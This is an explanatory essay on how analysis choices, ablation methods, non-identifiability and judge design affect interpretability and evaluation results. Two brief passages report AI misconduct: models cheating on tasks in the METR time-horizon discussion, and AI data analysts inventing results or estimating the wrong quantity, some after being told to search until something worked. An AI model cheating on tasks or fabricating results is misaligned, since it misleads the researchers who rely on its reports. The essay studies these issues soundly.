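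This leads to three types of decision. In a *Type E* decision, the options are equivalent for practical purposes, so they belong in one multiverse. In a *Type N* decision, the options are not equivalent and there is good reason to prefer one. The analyst should drop the inferior option or, if it answers a different question, analyse it separately. In a *Type U* decision, nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or which is better if they aren't. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend exploring these options side by side without pooling them.

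To show what happens when an analyst ignores these differences, they simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Four biomarkers measured inflammation, one of them poorly. The mechanical multiverse combined 19 ways of using the biomarkers, all 16 subsets of four control variables, and four rules for outliers, for a total of 1,216 specifications. The estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25 with a median of 0.01, and only 27% were significant, so a reader would probably have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

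Much of the problem came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. Among people who are equally tired, those with little inflammation are more likely to be depressed, since something must account for their fatigue. Controlling for fatigue adds this artificial negative relationship to the real positive one. Half of the 16 subsets of control variables include fatigue, so 608 of the 1,216 specifications had this bias.

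After sorting the decisions, Del Giudice and Gangestad kept two combinations of biomarkers and three outlier rules. They ran these six specifications once without fatigue and once with it, because an analyst might not know whether fatigue causes depression or results from it. Without fatigue, the estimates lay between 0.14 and 0.16, and all were significant. With fatigue, they lay between −0.04 and 0.01. The estimates are steady under each causal assumption, with a range of 0.02 without fatigue and 0.05 with it. Pooling all twelve would widen the range to 0.20 and make the result look fragile.

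The simulation was built to make this point, with a known true effect. An analyst with real data would have two stable answers and no way to choose between them, because both causal assumptions predict the same pattern of correlations. She would at least know what to investigate next.

Researchers disagree about control variables in real studies too. In an early version of their paper, Simonsohn and colleagues wrote that analyses with different controls usually answer different questions and do not belong in a robustness test. Chirag Patel and colleagues had run such a test in 2015, when they estimated predictors of mortality under every combination of 13 controls, or 8,192 models for each predictor. One of the controls was heart disease. If a risk factor kills people by causing heart disease, controlling for heart disease removes part of the effect, so the estimate should change.

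### The ablation as part of the question

The choice of ablation raises the same problem. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, from 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders list six decisions behind a test of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths
- what replacement value to use
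- whether to ablate at every position in the text or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one of these decisions.

They then re-examined the best-known circuit for the naming task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87% after ablating whole components at particular positions, replacing their activity with average activity. Ablating edges instead of components gave substantially higher scores. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Using activity from a different prompt instead of the average also lowered them, although this difference was not statistically significant with edge ablation. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%,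 which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below 0%, which means it favoured the wrong name.

The faithfulness score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. The original study averaged the margins over all prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's, as the usual formula does. One could also divide for each prompt and then average the ratios. Suppose the full model has margins of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3.2 and 1.0. The first method gives 4.2/4.5 = 93%, while the second averages 80% and 200% to get 140%. The second method gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the full model's margin is close to zero, and this probably explains why Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores of tens of thousands of percent.

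They also studied a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so the right circuit is known. At each position, the program computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. The only information the program uses from one edge is each character's position, which is the same for every input. The model therefore still works when the edge's activity is replaced with activity from another input, but fails when it is replaced with zeros, because that removes the position. As a result, the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement with activity from another input.

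An earlier study judged three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three ablated components by substituting activity from other inputs, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues compared the algorithms' results with the circuit for the matching ablation and found that all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher also names the ablation and the metric. In the naming task, a zero-ablation circuit has to include whatever determines that a name should come next, while an average-ablation circuit need not.

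In statistics, an *estimand* is the quantity a study aims to estimate, as distinct from the procedure for estimating it. The two ablations have different estimands, so their estimates can disagree even if both are correct.

This defence has limits. An author whose circuit fails under zero ablation can always say afterwards that zero ablation tests something different. That reply is convincing if the original claim was about choosing the right name once the model is going to output a name. If the claim was simply that the circuit performs the task, the low score counts against it, and the author should narrow the claim. The defence also doesn't cover every result. The published circuit consists of edges at specified positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the test that fits it best. That test gave a median score well above 100%, and the critique's concern about this result is justified.

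### Sorting the choices in circuits, features and evaluations

Del Giudice and Gangestad's types can be applied to the choices in interpretability and evaluation roughly as follows. Some of these classifications are debatable.

| Decision | Options | Type |
|---|---|---|
| What to ablate, for a circuit made of edges | Edges or whole components | N: edges match the claim |
| Replacement value | Zeros or an average | N: different estimands |
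| Replacement value | An average or activity from another prompt | U |
| Prompts used to compute the average | A few or many | N: different precision |
| Text collection, for a claim about web text | Two large samples of web pages | E |
| Text collection, for a claim about a feature in general | Web pages or computer code | N: different domains |
| Successes achieved by cheating | Count as failures or as successes | N: different estimands |

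The choice in the fourth row can affect results. Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the naming circuit rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the average. The original study had used about seven per template.

Whether a difference in results between text collections is a problem depends on the claim. A feature might be described as representing diseases in one collection and computer viruses in GitHub. This is not a problem if each description specifies its domain. But a researcher who claims to know what the feature represents in general cannot set aside the GitHub result, because her claim also covers code.

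How to score cheating is a similar choice. METR's time horizon describes the tasks a model completes by permitted means if cheating counts as failure, and by any means if cheating counts as success. The second may matter more to someone worried about misuse. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated could estimate how well it would do if it never cheated, but only if it would have succeeded in those attempts as often as in the others. If models mostly cheat when they are stuck, the estimate is too high, which is an error even if the analyst chose a different estimand.

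### When several explanations fit all the evidence

Two analysts can agree on what quantity to estimate, have unlimited data, make no mistakes and still disagree if the evidence permits more than one answer. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable.

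They trained very small networks so that they could check every possibility. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The algorithms always give the same outputs but take different intermediate steps, so there seems to be a fact about which one the network uses.

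Méloux and colleagues looked for that answer in two ways. First, they listed every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8, or 45,543 in total.

The second method started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a possible placement of these values, the researchers changed one in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only the two algorithms above and found 159 placements that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm. So even intervening on the network's internal states could not establish which algorithm it used.

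They repeated the experiment with other random seeds and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

The 85 circuits are not all rival theories, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. The second method avoids some of this double counting by keeping only placements that no larger one contains. XOR also has only four input combinations, so the behaviour puts few constraints on the explanation. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, which suggests that richer behaviour reduces the number, though perhaps not by enough. In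 a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model's behaviour, so the size of the problem there is unknown. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Reliability tests can miss non-identifiability. A deterministic search that breaks ties the same way each time will always return the same one of the 85 circuits. A search that breaks ties randomly would return many different circuits and look unreliable, even though each of them passes the test perfectly.

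Whether it is a problem that several explanations fit the same network depends on the purpose. If an engineer only wants to predict or change what the network does, any explanation that works may be good enough. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs stricter criteria. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation.

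### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

Disagreement between two analyses can thus come from finite-sample noise, different estimands or non-identifiability. More data and a shared definition of the target help to tell these apart:

| Cause | As samples grow | When both analysts adopt one definition |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-sample noise | The gap shrinks towards zero | The gap remains until samples grow |
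| Different estimands | The gap settles at a fixed size | The gap closes |
| Non-identifiability | Different explanations remain | Different explanations remain, and each passes the other's tests |

The tiny transformer is a clear example of the second row. The search algorithms' results differed from the supposed correct answer until both were based on the same ablation, and then they matched it exactly.

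This test takes more work in a trained language model. The circuit in the running example scored 0.86 under average ablation and 0.41 under zero ablation. If the second score is lower because zero ablation also removes the parts that prepare the model to output a name, adding those parts to the circuit should raise that score close to 0.86. If it stays near 0.41, zero ablation has probably damaged something unrelated to the task, and the explanation that the two ablations estimate different quantities is wrong.

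A new kind of test can help resolve non-identifiability. Two circuits that match the model equally well on one template may differ on another template or a related task. If they do, the original evidence was insufficient to choose between them, and the new evidence favours one. If both pass every test anyone can devise, the researcher can safely claim only what the two circuits have in common.

Sometimes two analyses still disagree when they have more data and use the same definition. If only one of them passes the tests, the other is wrong. For example, a fast approximation to an edge's effect has the same estimand as the exact calculation, so any difference between the two is an error in the approximation.

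### Lists that are too short or too long

An analyst can make almost any result look stable by varying only choices that hardly matter, or fragile by adding bad options. Del Giudice and Gangestad worry mainly about adding bad options, because the number of specifications multiplies with each decision. If five decisions have two options each and only one option per decision is justified, the justified specification is one of 32, or 3%. With three options per decision, it is one of 243, or 0.4%. They compare such analyses to black holes because a true effect can disappear into them, while the number of specifications makes the result look authoritative.

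The same is true of optional control variables. If including one variable, such as fatigue, biases the estimate, half of all subsets of controls will give a biased estimate. With three such variables, seven eighths would, and even the median specification would normally be biased.

Del Giudice and Gangestad's most striking real example is a 2019 study of digital technology and adolescents' well-being by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. One questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80. The study's multiverse included more than 15,000 shortened versions of the questionnaires, some with a single item, for which Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate a reliability of 0.14. Measurement noise shrinks a correlation in proportion to the square root of the reliability, so a single item should show a correlation only 42% as large as the full scale's (√(0.14/0.80)). Including thousands of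 shortened versions therefore pulls the typical estimate towards zero through measurement noise alone.

Linde and colleagues recommend a small multiverse that varies only the most important decisions, partly because a larger one would take too much computation. They admit that choosing those decisions is itself a researcher degree of freedom, and they suggest preregistering the choice. In one example, they reanalyzed a published finding that news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it, varying six decisions for 144 combinations. Every estimate was positive, but some intervals included zero, and a shorter list of decisions could easily have missed those intervals.

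Del Giudice and Gangestad expect the objection that their types let analysts pick whichever list gives the desired result. They answer that analysts must justify each classification with evidence or theory that others can criticise. This helps, but analysts who have already seen the results can usually find a rationale. Their worked example uses a better safeguard. They judged the poor biomarker by its correlations with the other biomarkers, without looking at its correlation with depression. A researcher who studies circuits could similarly check whether an ablation keeps activations within their normal range before she sees its effect on the faithfulness score. Another safeguard is to have independent raters judge which paths are equivalent, as in a tutorial by Tom Heyman and colleagues that Balaji and colleagues cite.

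### When the analyst is a language model

Language models can now carry out a whole data analysis, from cleaning the data to writing the report. This blurs the line between a run and a configuration. When a person reruns her script, her choices stay the same. When she gives a model the same instructions a second time, it writes a new script and may make different choices. The variance between such runs has two parts:

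variance between runs = variance due to different choices + variance that remains when the choices are fixed

If the data stay the same and the scripts contain no random steps, each script always returns the same number, so rerunning it adds no spread. The entire spread then comes from analysis choices, even though the researcher only asked for repeated runs.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google analyse twelve years of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models estimated how the rate of reappointment depended on the number of appointments. Each model made ten attempts with every combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, for a total of 480. Identical settings often gave different estimates, even at temperature 0. The estimates formed clusters, and the differences arose mainly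 while the models prepared the data. Some models left out files or read years differently, and their handling of ties and missing values varied. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion.

The instructions deliberately left such details open, as a manager's instructions to a junior analyst might. A complete specification would presumably have reduced the spread. Bertran and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the soccer study. The resulting estimates clustered around that team's own, so the undocumented steps seem to have mattered little in that case.

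In their main experiment, Bertran and colleagues had four language models analyze the soccer data, a trial of AI-assisted programming, and a survey about television news and political views. They fixed the estimand for each dataset so that disagreements would not come from analysts answering different questions. They also gave the models one of five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. The other two told the model to look for supporting results, and the stronger of these encouraged it to keep trying analyses until something worked.

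Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the records of all 4,946 runs and accepted 3,303 (67%). It rejected runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. In the television study, the accepted runs' estimates still differed in the direction of the effect. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking persona in the television study, and by 66 points in the programming study.

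Those two figures reflect how easily a user can steer the analysis more than ordinary analytic stability, since the strongest persona had instructions to do what careful analysts avoid. The auditor rejected 57% of that persona's runs, compared with 23% for the neutral persona. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor is also a weak point, because the same model was one of the four analysts and its runs had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. It may have been the best analyst, or it may have been lenient towards choices it would have made itself.

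To tell afterward whether runs repeated the same analysis or varied it, a researcher has to know which choices each run used, and the written reports don't fully show them. Balaji and colleagues used language models to extract the decisions from 204 of the AI analyses of the soccer data and from the scripts of 19 human teams. The prose alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared only in the code.

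They did not start from a fixed list of decisions. Their system, ForkSCOPE, groups choices that answer the same analytic question into a *fork*, provided that a single analysis could not sensibly make both. It found 317 forks. To see which ones divided the analysts, Balaji and colleagues computed an effective number of options:

effective options = 1 / Σp²

where p is the share of analyses that took each option. A fork that splits the analyses evenly in two has 2 effective options, while a split of 90% to 10% gives only 1.2. Seventeen forks had more than 1.5 and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses. Many common decisions had no counterpart in the list that Bertran and colleagues had drawn up for the same data, so even a careful list written in advance can be too short.

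Balaji and colleagues then tried to predict the AI analysts' results from 36 forks. On held-out analyses, the forks explained 29% of the variation in verdicts but only 8% of the variation in the log odds ratio. The fork that affected the verdict most was how the analyst computed standard errors, which can change whether a result is significant without changing the estimate. Because the data were the same, almost all of the remaining variation must also come from the scripts. It probably reflects rare choices and combinations that a simple model fitted to 204 analyses cannot capture. Breznau's unexplained 95.2% may have a similar cause.

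ForkSCOPE relies on language models too, so its output also changes between runs. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached were the same in two independent builds, but the rarely used forks differed. With identical input, the total number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. The result also depends on which model reads the code. In one comparison, replacing Claude Opus with Claude Sonnet roughly doubled the share of decisions that seemed to go unmentioned, and Balaji and colleagues do not yet know which model was more accurate.

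## What should a study run and report?

The researcher with the twenty-component circuit wants readers to see how much her result varies between runs and how much between analyses. She can plan for this in five steps:

1. State the claim and the estimand. "This circuit performs the task" is too vague to test. "On prompts from this template, the circuit keeps at least 80% of the margin between the names when everything outside it has its average activity" specifies the prompts, the metric, the ablation and a result that would refute the claim.
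2. List the analysis choices and give a reason for every option. Mahale goes further and requires a citation for each. Options that change the estimand, such as zero ablation here, belong on a separate list.
3. Say what a repeated run redraws, and check that it really does. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were at first exact copies of earlier ones, because the service that passed requests to the models had stored the answers. A study that missed this would have found its judges perfectly consistent.
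4. Run several repetitions inside each of several specifications, on the same prompt samples where possible.
5. Report the spread between runs and the spread between specifications separately. Also report which runs failed or were discarded, and why. In one part of *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a judge returned so many empty answers that the analysis had to leave it out, along with 12 of 50 test items. Without that information, readers would have believed in a larger panel than the one behind the results.

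The metric belongs in the first step because a result can repeat well and still not support the claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical audit. The audited study claims to have found the components that a model uses to flag possible heart attacks as urgent from short patient descriptions. The auditors reproduce its main results with new seeds and equivalent prompts, but notice that it measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they use the margin between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several of the components have no effect or a negative one.

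Restoring a component's normal activity might raise the probability of "urgent" from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.40 to 0.60. Both labels have gained probability from other words, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent", so the decision has not changed. The rise in the probability of "urgent", taken alone, would make the component seem to favour that label.

### How to divide 60 runs

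Suppose the researcher can afford 60 runs. The standard deviation is 0.10 between specifications and 0.02 between runs of the same specification. The variance formula for choices and runs gives the uncertainty of her overall average:

| Design | Standard error of the average | Can it estimate run noise? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 specification, 60 runs | 0.100 | Yes |
| 20 specifications, 3 runs each | 0.023 | Yes |
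| 50 specifications, 10 of them run twice | 0.014 | Roughly |
| 60 specifications, 1 run each | 0.013 | No |

Every row has 60 runs in total, so run noise contributes almost the same amount in each. Only the contribution from analysis choices shrinks as the number of specifications grows. Running each specification once is therefore best if the study only needs to estimate the average.

With the last design, she could not tell how much of the spread came from her analysis choices and how much from run noise. Her 60 scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.102 whether the choices contributed 0.10 and run noise 0.02, or the reverse, so she would not know whether to examine her choices or collect more prompts. With 20 specifications run three times each, she can estimate the run variance with a relative standard error of about 22%, and the choice variance with one of about 32%. The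 design with ten repeated specifications estimates the run variance with a relative standard error of 45%, which is still precise enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.02 from one of 0.10.

The small standard errors in the table are also correct only if the specifications are independent draws. But 60 specifications are more likely to be combinations of, say, five ablations, four metrics and three thresholds. If nearly all the variation comes from the ablation, the study has only five independent values, and the standard error is 0.10/√5 = 0.045 instead of 0.013.

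### When an average is the wrong summary

Averaging over specifications makes sense only if they are interchangeable ways of estimating one quantity. Average and zero ablation have different estimands, so the researcher should report both scores side by side. Some results cannot be averaged. In Mahale's grid, for example, the two most common statements were that a behaviour is in early layers and that the same behaviour is in late layers. A compromise of "middle layers" would match only 8.5% of the usable specifications.

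Even when an average makes sense, its standard error does not measure how much two analysts' results might differ. Suppose the 20 specifications average 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between them. The 95% interval for the average is about 0.81 to 0.91, which supports the claim that faithfulness is at least 0.80 on average. But about 27% of specifications would score below 0.80, and a colleague who picked one of those would reject the claim.

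Researchers should also report the range of scores and which choices produced the highest and lowest. The range tends to grow with the number of specifications. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, the range averages about 0.17 for three specifications and 0.37 for twenty. If readers compare only the ranges, a study can therefore look more fragile just because it tried more specifications.

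### Why more test items cannot replace more judges

Benchmarks with language-model judges need the same kind of planning. A judge may like one system's style and dislike another's. If it does so on every item, adding items only measures its preference more precisely. *Ask Which, Not How Good* puts this in a formula for the error that affects comparisons between systems. With one run of each judge on each item, it is:

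error variance = (system-by-item variance)/I + (system-by-judge variance)/J + (remaining variance)/(IJ)

Here I is the number of items and J the number of judges. The number of items does not appear in the second term. With a single judge and unlimited items, the generalizability coefficient therefore cannot exceed

(system variance) / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

The experiment behind this result used 42 systems and nine judges, who graded answers from 0 to 5. For MT-Bench, the system variance was 0.044 and the ceiling was 0.60, which implies a system-by-judge variance of about 0.029. The table shows what the published variances imply for some other designs:

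| Judges | Items | Gradings per system | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.59 |
| 25 | 30 | 750 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 60 | 360 | 0.80 |

Adding a second judge helps slightly more than adding 270 items. But the paper's advice to add judges before items needs a qualification, because more judges cannot remove the system-by-item variance either. The paper's figure of 25 judges for a coefficient of 0.80 is high partly because it assumes only 30 items. Six judges and 60 items do equally well with about half the gradings. As the budget grows, the best design in the paper's own calculations also increases both, from four judges and 30 items to ten judges and 108 items. The best design always has one run per judge and item, which again leaves no way to estimate run noise.

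These numbers depend on the judges. The panel of nine included a deliberately weak model, an older model and a second copy of one judge, accessed through another provider. MT-Bench's ceiling rises to 0.80 with only the six current models. The second copy added almost no independent information, so a panel should consist of different models.

Changing how the judges grade may be cheaper than hiring more of them. When the study replaced its general instructions with MT-Bench's own, the number of judges needed at 30 items fell from 18 to 3, with systems, items and judges held fixed. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.99, although only 11 systems were tested. Pairwise grading adds its own error, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. It also measures a win rate against a particular opponent instead of a grade.

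The formula also gives the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can reliably detect. With one judge and MT-Bench's full 80 items, this is 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that *Ask Which, Not How Good* collected from published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17. The improvements could still be real. The calculation treats the judge as a random draw from a panel, so a claim about one named judge's scores has a smaller error. But most readers probably take such claims to mean that the new system is better, whoever the judge is.

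### Three published thresholds

Researchers have proposed pass marks for circuits, feature scores, and statements that companies might file with regulators, but each covers only some of the five steps.

| Protocol | What varies | Pass mark | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Resampled prompts, at least 100 times | Mean Jaccard overlap above 0.8 | No pass mark for analysis choices |
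| Stability Check, van der Ben and colleagues | One factor, by default the draw of passages | ICC of at least 0.5, and top-k overlap at least twice chance | Other factors and interactions |
| Filing rule, Mahale | All listed specifications | Modal share of at least 1 minus a tolerance | Does not separate runs from choices |

Méloux and colleagues call their overlap threshold of 0.8 tentative, and the average overlap in their own bootstrap experiments was 0.56. They also recommend testing other settings and interventions, but give no threshold for those tests. Whether two circuits pass depends partly on their size. Circuits of equal size must share about 89% of their edges to reach 0.8, so two ten-edge circuits that share nine edges pass (9/11 = 0.82), but two eight-edge circuits that share seven fail (7/9 = 0.78). A hundred resamples are enough to estimate the overlap well, but raising it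 takes more prompts or a less noisy search.

The result of the Stability Check depends on which factor the researcher varies. None of the four autointerpretability scores reached an ICC of 0.5 when van der Ben and colleagues redrew the passages, but detection passed on both models when they changed the explaining model instead. An author could report only the second test and truthfully claim a pass. Redrawing passages is a sensible default, but it tests only reliability.

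A failed check does not have to end the study, because averaging over several draws makes the scores more reliable. The ICC of an average over m draws is

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Detection on Pythia-160M had an ICC of 0.178 for single draws. Five draws would raise this to 0.52, just above the threshold. On Apertus-8B, where the ICC was 0.071, reaching the threshold would take 14 draws. These estimates assume that the noise is independent between draws.

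Van der Ben and colleagues also provide a checklist of what to report: the text collection, how the passages were selected, the number of draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability. The checklist should also include the scoring model, which they acknowledge can affect the scores.

Mahale's filing rule comes closest to a test of analytic stability. The analyst lists the defensible specifications, uses published code to turn each result into a statement, and may file the most common statement if its share is high enough. With a tolerance of 0.20, the share must be at least 0.80. Mahale sees it as an advantage that regulators need not decide which analysis is correct. They would still have to decide which analyses belong on the list, and the result can depend on that. If three of five specifications give "early layers", the share is 0.60 and the statement can't be filed.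 If the analyst adds five slight variants of those three that also give "early layers", the share rises to 0.80 and the statement can be filed.

The rule also excludes specifications that found no circuit when calculating the share, although Mahale requires authors to report how many there were. If 90 of 100 specifications find no circuit and the other ten agree, the share is 100%. In Mahale's grid, the most common statement had a share of 41% among usable specifications but 20% among all those that ran. The rule also counts seeds as specifications, so a failure could come from run noise or from analysis choices.

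All these thresholds rest on convention. Van der Ben and colleagues take their ICC categories from a guideline that Terry Koo and Mae Li published in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine* in 2016, and note that lower values can be acceptable in some applications. They do not derive the factor of two for top-k overlap. Mahale's tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 are guesses about what an assessor would accept, and the 0.8 in *Ask Which, Not How Good* is also customary. A better threshold comes from the claim. If a researcher claims a faithfulness of at least 0.80, the relevant result is the number of defensible specifications that give a value below 0.80, whatever the ICC or the overlap.

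### Deciding in advance and using one pipeline

Preregistration makes it harder to choose specifications by their results. Mahale kept a dated log of every departure from the plan and noted whether each came before or after seeing the affected result. Noting the order is useful because most studies need some changes, and a change made before seeing the result is much less worrying.

A plan can also commit the analyst to a poor rule. Mahale knew from a small trial that the rule for accepting circuits would discard far more results under some metrics than under others. Mahale disclosed this but kept the rule, so most of the final results came from one metric. In such a case, a study should report both the planned analysis and a better one. Mahale did this by adding a comparison limited to circuits of equal size.

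Another remedy is for everyone to use the same pipeline. This removes disagreement caused by the choices the pipeline fixes, and it is often the right way to compare models or autoencoders. But agreement does not show that the pipeline is right. If every laboratory in the heart attack example measured only the probability of "urgent", they would all identify the same components and be wrong about the decision. A shared pipeline can also make such an error harder to notice, because nobody runs the analysis that would reveal it.

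A standards body could also specify a minor analysis choice and omit an important one. In Mahale's grid, the metric explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size but had the largest effect of any single choice on the final statement. A standard based on a pilot study of circuit size alone would have left the metric unspecified. Before adopting a standard, researchers need to know which choices affect the claim. Ideally, they would also test the pipeline on a model whose mechanism is known, such as a tiny transformer built from a program.

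### Keeping the edges that always appear

Instead of choosing one set of settings, a researcher can keep the parts of a circuit that many settings agree on. Parekh's method, CIRCUS, starts from an attribution graph, a map of how strongly a model's features affect one another on one prompt. It prunes the graph with several combinations of two thresholds, one for features and one for edges, and gives each edge a stability score:

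stability = (number of settings that keep the edge) / (number of settings)

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Those with at least 0.5 are "contingent", and the rest count as noise.

If every stricter setting keeps a subset of what the looser ones keep, the consensus is simply the strictest setting's result, so a study should include settings that are not nested in this way. When Parekh used three nested settings, the consensus matched the strictest one on all 70 test prompts. Parekh then combined loose feature thresholds with strict edge thresholds and the reverse. With nine settings of this kind, the consensus matched a single setting on only 8 prompts. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the settings' circuits but kept 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. In a test that copied activations from one prompt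 to another, the features in the consensus circuit shifted the answer 57% as far as all the features in the union did. The same number of random features shifted it 20% as far.

The method added only 5.5% to the computing time, because all the settings prune the same graph. For the same reason, the consensus is not evidence that a result would hold for new prompts, other attribution methods or other ablations. Parekh's blog post about the method, *The Parliament in the Model*, also describes varying the examples and the attribution method, but the paper's experiments varied only the thresholds.

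Consensus can also discard real mechanisms. Suppose a model has two routes to the same answer, and half of the searches return route A while the other half return route B. Every edge has a stability of 0.5, so neither the strict consensus nor a circuit of edges found in more than half of the searches contains either route. With three equally good routes, each edge has a stability of one third, and CIRCUS would classify all of them as noise. This is a realistic worry because Bayat Makou and colleagues found many circuits that seemed to perform the same function.

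Parekh recognises the problem and recommends reporting contingent edges as possible alternative pathways. In one analysis, these edges carried 45% of the total influence. Parekh also reports 78% for the consensus circuit in a similar analysis, so the two percentages can't be shares of the same total, but the contingent edges are clearly not negligible.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a related idea to data by repeating the circuit search on 1,000 subsamples and leaving out neurons on which the results are split. The resulting circuits were smaller and more accurate than those from a majority vote over the same subsamples. This suggests that many of the excluded neurons were irrelevant, but the results would also be split on two neurons that were interchangeable.

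To tell redundancy from noise, the researcher can remove route A alone, route B alone, and then both, checking each time whether the model still gives the right answer. If the model fails only when both are removed, the study should report that either A or B is sufficient, which no single consensus circuit can express.

### Audits by other researchers

A researcher's own list contains only the choices she thought of, so it helps if other people examine the study. Lan and colleagues describe a case in which two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs a mathematical operation. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that their results couldn't be compared directly because they had used different methods.

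One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of single figures, which now tend to get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. The platform would also link each claim to the specific results and assumptions behind it, and warn everyone who relied on the claim if one of these turned out to be wrong.

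Their draft audit for circuit studies has ten steps, including checking that the metric fits the hypothesis, reproducing some of the results, and repeating the analysis with other metrics, corrupted prompts, seeds and prompt distributions. The step that repeats the analysis combines repeated runs with changes of analysis. Auditors should record the two separately so that, if a result is unstable, they can tell which one caused it.

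Lan and colleagues expect the objection that the field is too young and changes too quickly for standards. They answer that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general approaches such as circuit discovery are likely to last. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't address incentives. Checking someone else's work takes time and brings little prestige, and the proposed remedy, public portfolios of reviews, is untested. The platform as a whole is also untested and has no active users yet. A community that shares a mistaken habit could also vote it into the guidelines.

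### Smaller designs

Researchers can usually change the last steps of an analysis without running the model again. Mahale, for example, could reuse each circuit search for twelve combinations of metric and threshold. A researcher with little money can therefore vary all the late choices and only a few early ones, such as the ablation, as long as she reports which early choices she did not vary.

A researcher can start from one main specification and change one choice at a time instead of testing every combination. With five decisions and two options each, this takes 6 specifications instead of 32, or 18 runs instead of 96 if each specification is run three times.

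This design misses interactions because it never changes two choices at once. Suppose the main specification gives 0.86, changing the metric gives 0.85, and changing how the prompts are corrupted gives 0.84. The result looks stable, but changing both could give 0.45. Interactions can be large in practice. In Mahale's grid, most of the variation in circuit size came from the interaction between the ablation and the method of corrupting prompts.

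If the researcher suspects that a particular pair of choices interact, she can run one more specification that combines them. Otherwise she can run the 16 of the 32 combinations in which an even number of choices differ from the main specification. If interactions among three or more choices are negligible, these 16 are enough to estimate the average, the five single effects and the ten pairwise interactions. Since that is 16 estimates from 16 combinations, she still has to repeat some of them to estimate run noise.
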